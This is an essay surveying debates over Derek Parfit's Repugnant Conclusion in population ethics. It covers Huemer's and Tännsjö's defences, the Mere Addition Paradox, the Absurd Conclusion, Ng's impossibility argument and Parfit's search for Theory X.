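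Parfit adds that we should not appeal to other parts of morality to avoid the conclusion that Z would be better. The Total Principle, which leads to this conclusion, is a claim about beneficence, the part of morality concerned with human well-being. A separate principle about justice or rights might imply that we should not create Z, but it would not refute the claim that Z would be better.

### Whether to trust the intuition

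All of these replies assume that our reaction to Z is good evidence, and later defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion have attacked that assumption. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that several biases turn us against Z. We imagine living in each world and prefer A, although the question is not where we would like to live. Our feelings hardly change when a million becomes a billion. We also underestimate how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if we could fold it fifty times, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, we can easily mistake a slightly good life for a slightly bad one.

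The point about preferences is fair, but Parfit could accept it. He argues in chapter 18 that choosing A because we would be better off there is not impartial, since it assumes that we would exist in either case. Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian who had defended the conclusion in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), tried to correct for this. As Huemer reports, Tännsjö asks us to compare the certainty of a life in Z with a small chance of a life in A and a large chance of ceasing to exist. In the same chapter, Parfit rejects a different test, in which we suppose that we might never exist. He replies that we can imagine a history in which we never existed, but cannot suppose that the actual history might turn out to be like that. This reply does not apply to Tännsjö's gamble, because people who already exist can suppose that they might cease to exist. But the gamble measures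 how much someone would risk for a better life, which may not show whether it is better for more people to exist.

The paper example is a weaker objection than it seems. People misjudge the thickness because they get the arithmetic wrong, whereas Parfit agrees that Z has the greater total but denies that this makes it better.

Huemer's worry about large numbers, which he shares with John Broome, is more serious. In 2016 Parfit granted that people often misjudge large numbers, and that many underestimate what natural selection can do in millions of years. But he denied that this is why we reject Z. He said we believe that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than A, and that we can understand this belief without picturing any particular number. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, makes a similar argument about whether enough mild hangnail pains, each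 felt by a different person, could be worse than two years of torture for one person. He thinks the answer "no" has decent intuitive support that does not depend on grasping large numbers. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds Broome's and Huemer's arguments unconvincing.

Parfit's reply shows that we understand the belief, but not that it is reliable. Someone might come to believe that no number is enough because they cannot feel the difference between a billion lives and a trillion. A smaller case avoids this problem. Ten people at level 100 have a lower total than 3,000 people at level 0.38, and we can picture 3,000 people quite well, so anyone who still thinks the ten are the better population is not being misled by huge numbers. But Parfit set his threshold at ten billion to avoid small populations, where more people think that numbers matter, so our judgment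 about the small case cannot settle whether the belief is right about large ones.

Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, changes the lives instead of the numbers. He suggests that we may overrate our own lives, and that lives in Z might be quite like ordinary ones, with ups and downs that almost cancel out. He also imagines A as the last generation on Earth, which uses up all the resources, and Z as people living modestly on the same resources for millions of years. This example may well weaken the preference for A, but it also adds the survival of humanity to the comparison, which many people care about for its own sake.

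In Tännsjö's strangest example, A consists of ten billion blue whales, which are never hungry or worried, and Z consists of ordinary people whose troubles almost outweigh their happiness. He doubts that A is obviously better here. He argues that we should rely on the intuition against Z only if it holds however we fill in the details.

That is too demanding. The Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about *any* population of at least ten billion very well-off people, so one such population that no Z could surpass would refute it, as Tännsjö admits. Parfit's statement is also about people, not whales. But the example does suggest that people who reject Z object partly to the loss of art, friendship and the other best things in life, not only to the low level of well-being. Parfit had partly conceded this in 1986, when he wrote that Z would be less repugnant if it kept those things.

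## Parfit's search for Theory X

Parfit wanted a theory of beneficence on which Z would be worse than A, and he called it Theory X. In chapter 18 of *Reasons and Persons*, Theory X must solve the Non-Identity Problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and have acceptable implications in every case, including those in which our choices affect who exists and how many. In the Concluding Chapter (p. 443), Parfit lists four specific demands. Theory X must also avoid what he calls the Absurd Conclusion and solve the Mere Addition Paradox. He came across these two problems while trying to meet the first two demands.

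### What is good for people

Parfit first tries to keep Narveson's idea that happiness matters because it is good for people, while dropping Narveson's claim that we cannot benefit someone by causing them to exist. He says that existing can be good for a person, but not that it is better for them than never existing, because that would imply that never existing would have been worse for them.

The Narrow Principle holds that one outcome is worse than another if it would be worse for, or bad for, the people who exist in it. This would explain why many people think it wrong to have a child whose life would be wretched, but see no moral reason to have a happy one. A wretched life is bad for the child who lives it, but if a couple do not have a happy child, no child exists for whom that is bad. The principle cannot solve the Non-Identity Problem, however, because a policy that ruins the further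 future is neither worse for nor bad for people who owe their existence to it and have lives worth living. For the same reason, the principle implies that Z would not be worse than A.

The principle can also contradict itself. Suppose that in one outcome Jack has a terrible life and Jill never exists, while in the other Jill has a terrible life and Jack never exists. The principle implies that each outcome is worse than the other, because the first is bad for Jack and the second is bad for Jill.

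Parfit's two Wide Principles compare how good each outcome is for the people in it, even if different people exist in each. This solves the Non-Identity Problem, since conserving resources would benefit future people more than a wasteful policy would benefit the people who would live instead. The Wide Total Principle adds up the benefits, so it ranks outcomes as the Total Principle does and implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit thinks this version is harder to reject than the original Total Principle. We could object that the original treats people as mere containers for happiness, but it is harder to deny that an outcome is better if people benefit more.

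The Wide Average Principle ranks outcomes by the average benefit per person, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit also tries a version that counts what people would gain or lose if one outcome turned into another. He assigns levels of 100, 76 and 58 to A, B and C, each with twice as many people as the one before. If A turned into B, the original people would lose 24 each and an equal number of new people would gain 76 each, for an average gain of 26. Keeping A would spare its people a loss of 24 each, so B is better. C is better than B in the same way, with an average gain of 20 against a loss of 18. But turning A directly into C gives an average gain of 33, while keeping A spares its people a loss of 42 each, so A is better than C. Because these rankings form a cycle, Parfit goes back to the simpler version.

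### Three hells and the Egyptians

The Average Principle has a worse problem when lives are bad. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. The principle implies that Hell One is worse, although Hell Two contains almost a million times as much suffering.

Averaging over everyone who ever lives brings back the problem McMahan illustrated with the Stone Age. Parfit's example is ancient Egypt, and he thinks research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether someone should have a child. We could leave out the dead, but then it could be better if a disease made everyone except the French sterile. As long as the French would have been the best-off people anyway, the average would go up even if the disease left them slightly worse off.

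Hell Three is the case most damaging to the Average Principle, because it does not depend on which generations we count. Most people have lives much worse than nothing, and the tyrants who torment them promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less than their parents. The children would raise the average quality of life, so the principle implies that people ought to have them.

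### The Absurd Conclusion

Parfit next combines the view that quality of life always matters with the view that quantity matters too, but that its value within any period has an upper limit. This kind of limit led him to put ten billion people in A. On the combined view, no larger population could make up for a lower quality of life.

We cannot plausibly put the same kind of limit on the badness of suffering. If we did, then past some point it would hardly matter whether one more person had to endure agony, and Parfit finds that much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. But if the badness of suffering has no limit and the value of happiness does, a large enough population with lives far better than ours would be worse than the present one, merely because each life contained some intense suffering. Parfit calls this the Ridiculous Conclusion. He avoids it by denying that suffering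 in an extra life makes the outcome worse if that life is worth living.

Lives that are not worth living still cause a problem. Imagine a population in which nearly everyone lives far better than most of us do, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life worse than nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good lives can add at most 1,000 units of value in any century, that ten billion of them nearly reach this limit, and that each wretched life subtracts 1. If ten billion people live in each of 10,000 centuries, each century contains one wretched life and is worth about 999, so the whole history is worth nearly ten million. If all these people live in the same century, on many Earth-like planets, their good lives still add only 1,000 while the 10,000 wretched lives subtract 10,000, for a total of −9,000.

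This is the Absurd Conclusion. The two histories contain the same number of lives, of the same quality, but one is very good and the other very bad because of when people live. Applying the limit to all of history instead of to each century would make timing irrelevant, but both histories would then be worth −9,000, although the first ten billion people alone would be worth 999. Beard and Kaczmarek object in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that adding more groups with the same mix of lives could then turn a very good population into a very bad one.

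### The Valueless Level and the Lexical View

Parfit therefore removes the limit on the value of quantity and looks for another way to rank Z below A. One option is a Valueless Level, set somewhere above the point where life becomes worth living. Lives between that point and this level are good for the people who live them, but adding such lives does not make the outcome better.

The view that lives below a Valueless Level add no value has two awkward results. Suppose that, for each wretched life in some very large future population, ten billion people live just below the level. Their lives add nothing to outweigh the wretched ones, so it would be better if there were no future people at all. The view also implies that some enormous population just above the level would be better than ten billion people with superb lives. If the level is low, this second result is almost the Repugnant Conclusion,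 but raising the level makes the first result more absurd.

The other option, the Lexical View, resembles Cardinal Newman's belief that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least sin. Parfit calls lives below one level Mediocre and lives above a higher level Blissful. On this view, every extra life worth living makes the outcome better, but no number of Mediocre lives could have as much value as one Blissful life. Z would then be worse than A however many people Z contained.

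Parfit thinks that this view has the same two problems, with "Mediocre" in place of "Valueless". Numbers can still outweigh quality among lives above the Mediocre Level. He also argues in a note that ten billion Mediocre lives have less value than one Blissful life, so a single wretched life would more than outweigh them. But this assumes that a wretched life is at least as bad as a Blissful life is good, which a defender of the Lexical View could deny.

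### The Mere Addition Paradox

Chapter 19 develops the argument from Parfit's 1976 footnote. These numbers are invented, except that Parfit does put the quality of life in B at about four-fifths of that in A:

| Outcome | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 50 | 1,500 billion | 75 |
| B | 20 billion at 80 | 1,600 billion | 80 |

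Parfit sets A+ in a time before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. The extra people live in the Americas, and neither group knows that the other exists. In A, the Americas are empty.

It is hard to believe that A+ is worse than A. The extra people have lives worth living, they affect no one else, and nobody has treated them unjustly. Their existence lowers the average quality of life, but Parfit has already rejected the Average Principle. It also creates inequality. He agrees that it would be better if the extra people were as well off as everyone else, but denies that it would be better if they had never existed.

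If the best outcome is the one whose worst-off people are best off, A is better than A+, since its worst-off people live at 100 and those in A+ at 50. But A does better by this test only because the people at 50 don't exist in A. By the same test, it could be better if every nation except France ceased to exist, even if this left the French much worse off.

It is also hard to deny that B is better than A+. If A+ turned into B, the ten billion better-off people would each lose 20, but the ten billion worse-off people would each gain 30. There would be more happiness, and everyone would be equally well off. To deny that this is an improvement, we would have to accept what Parfit calls the Elitist View, on which gains and losses count for more when they fall on the best-off than when they fall on the worst-off.

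Yet most of us also believe that B is worse than A. These three beliefs are inconsistent. If A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then A+ must be worse than A, which we have just denied. Parfit warns that we cannot reject one belief simply because it conflicts with the other two, since this is true of each. To escape the paradox by saying that A+ is worse than A, we would have to find this believable when we compare only those two outcomes.

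One objection is that the argument involves a trick. Adding the extra people seems harmless, but by the time we reach B, the original group is worse off. Parfit answers by supposing that A+ was the actual state of the world in the ninth century and never changed. We can still ask whether it would have been better if the extra people had never lived, and whether a change to B would have been an improvement.

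Parfit argues that we can give up the belief that B is worse than A without having to go on to C, D and eventually Z. He appeals to the gap that Dworkin had pointed out between "not worse than" and "as good as", which Parfit explains through rough comparability. Suppose that a novelist and a poet are candidates for a literary prize, and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but the comparison with the novelist is so rough that neither the second poet nor the novelist is worse than the other. The first poet is then not worse than the novelist, and the novelist is not worse than the second poet, but the first poet is worse than the second. Similarly, each step from A to Z could lead to an outcome that is not worse than the one before, even though Z is worse than A. This does not help anyone who thinks that mere addition makes things better. For them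 A+ is better than A, so B is better than A, and the same reasoning leads all the way to Z.

In the second version of the paradox, every step is an improvement. The first step makes everyone in A+ better off and adds vast numbers of people with much poorer lives. Each later step takes a little from a better-off group and gives far more to an equally large worse-off group. Since "better than" is transitive, we must conclude that an enormous population with meagre lives would be better than A+. In the third version, the groups live at different times, some in caves that shelter them from an overheating Sun. Parfit can therefore also ask whether the people in the caves should have children and whether earlier generations should make sacrifices for them.

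Parfit did not find Theory X. Sidgwick had said of his own book that its first word was "Ethics" and its last "failure", and Parfit wrote that "failure" could have been the last word of Part Four. But he believed that other people could succeed if they tried.

### Mozart, Haydn and muzak

Two years later, in "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life", Parfit asked what might disappear on the way to Z. Perhaps the world would lose Mozart's music in the first redistribution, Haydn's in the second and Venice in the third. According to a view he called Perfectionism, a change can be for the worse if one of the best things in life is lost, even if people gain a great deal overall. Perfectionism differs from the Elitist View because it values the music itself and does not give priority to the people well off enough to hear it.

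To be plausible, Perfectionism has to block the redistribution in which Mozart is lost. Near the bottom of the scale, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody would deny the worst-off great benefits to preserve that. But Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak, so it is hard to see why losing Mozart should matter more than any gain in lesser goods. Parfit admitted that Perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy", though at least it was not "morally monstrous" like the Elitist View.

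### Ng's impossibility argument

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that there is no Theory X to find. In *What should we do about future generations?* (1989), Ng derives the Repugnant Conclusion from two principles. The first, the Mere Addition Principle, implies that A+ is not worse than A. The second is Non-Antiegalitarianism. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, states it as the principle that, of two populations of the same size, the one with both higher average well-being and more equality is better.

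A made-up example shows how quickly these principles lead to Z. Add ten trillion people at level 0.1 to the ten billion in A. The first principle implies that the result is not worse than A. Now suppose that everyone lives at 0.2 instead. The total rises from 2,000 billion to 2,002 billion and the inequality disappears, so the second principle implies that this is better. If all outcomes are precisely comparable, Z is therefore better than A. Rough comparability would only weaken this to the claim that Z is *not worse* than A, because the argument applies each principle just once.

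However, this redistribution is much easier to reject than the one from A+ to B. Ten billion people lose 99.8 each so that ten trillion can gain 0.1 each. We can doubt that this is an improvement without thinking that the best-off matter most. Non-Antiegalitarianism is therefore a stronger assumption than Parfit needed for his first paradox.

Ng himself accepted the Total Principle for impartial comparisons, while allowing people to give some extra weight to their own interests. He also offered a compromise, Theory X′, which gives extra people less weight as the population grows. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, classes it as a "variable value" principle. Suppose that we multiply average well-being by a weight that grows with the population but never exceeds 20, and that this weight is 10 for ten billion people and 13.3 for twenty billion. A, with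 ten billion people at level 100, is then worth 1,000, and a Z at level 0.2 can never be worth more than 4. But if we add ten billion people at level 10 to A, the value falls to about 730, although nobody is worse off. Theory X′ thus avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up the Mere Addition Principle in some cases. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, argue that, on plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time, such views have other implications that should seem just as repugnant to people who reject the Total Principle.

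### Parfit's last attempts

In 2016 Parfit defended a new version of the Lexical View, based on rough comparability, which he now called imprecision. He again held that every life worth living makes the world better, without any limit, but that no number of much less good lives could be better than many excellent ones. The usual objection is that lives form a continuum, and it is hard to believe that lives just above some point are worth more than any number just below it.

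Parfit replies that there need not be a point at which one life is lexically better than the next. The best life of an adult may not be lexically better than the best life of someone who stopped developing at twelve, and that life may not be lexically better than the best life of someone who stopped at eleven. But it does not follow from a chain of such comparisons that enough babies' lives could be better than the best adult lives.

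Parfit then considers an argument much like Ng's, in which the people in A rise from level 100 to level 200 while a million times as many people come into existence at level 1. Everyone then moves to level 2. He denies that this last change is for the better, since it would destroy all art, science and deep love. This is a reasonable reply to such a drastic change.

An argument that involves smaller changes in quality of life is harder to answer. The people in A rise from 100 to 101, a million times as many people are added at 95, and then everyone moves to 99. Parfit concedes that it is not plausible in itself to deny that the final step is an improvement, since the best-off lose only 2 and so many others gain 4. He denies it anyway, because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible. The belief that this step is an improvement may be the right one to give up, but by the standard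 of his own book, a paradox remains as long as that belief is hard to reject.

Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit's view still has objectionable implications. Rendall argues that ranking good lives lexically above mediocre ones does not solve the Mere Addition Paradox.

Beard and Kaczmarek are more optimistic, and think that Parfit's late work contains everything Theory X needs. They combine his 2016 view with a principle from his posthumous paper *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. According to this principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. But some number of people at level 100 would each benefit more, while twice as many at 75 would benefit more in total, and Parfit did not say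 how to weigh these two ways of being better. The proposal therefore leaves open the choice between A and B with which he began.

### Does Theory X have to avoid the conclusion?

Some philosophers and economists still treat the Repugnant Conclusion as something to avoid. Dagher (2025), in *My Current Solution to the Repugnant Conclusion*, stresses that it is a problem for everyone, not just utilitarians. The Mere Addition Paradox supports this point, since its premises do not include the Total Principle. The economics paper *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) tries to avoid both conclusions without dropping the field's standard axioms. The "Sadistic Conclusion" is Arrhenius's name for the claim that adding enough people with lives worth living can be worse than adding a smaller number whose lives are full of suffering.

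In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) pose the most serious challenge to the search. They argue that each of the usual formal definitions covers only some of the repugnant cases, and that every leading theory implies some kind of repugnant conclusion. Even the Average Principle can favour adding huge numbers of lives barely worth living. If 1,000 people already live at a welfare level of −10, adding ten people at 100 would raise the average to about −8.9, but adding 100,000 people at 0.1 would raise it to zero.

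If Spears and Budolfson are right, we cannot reject the Total Principle just because it has *some* repugnant implication. But the example works only because so many people are already suffering, and the extra lives raise the average without helping any of them. Parfit's comparison between A and Z involves no suffering. Someone could reasonably think a theory is better if it gets that simpler case right, even if it gets the other wrong.
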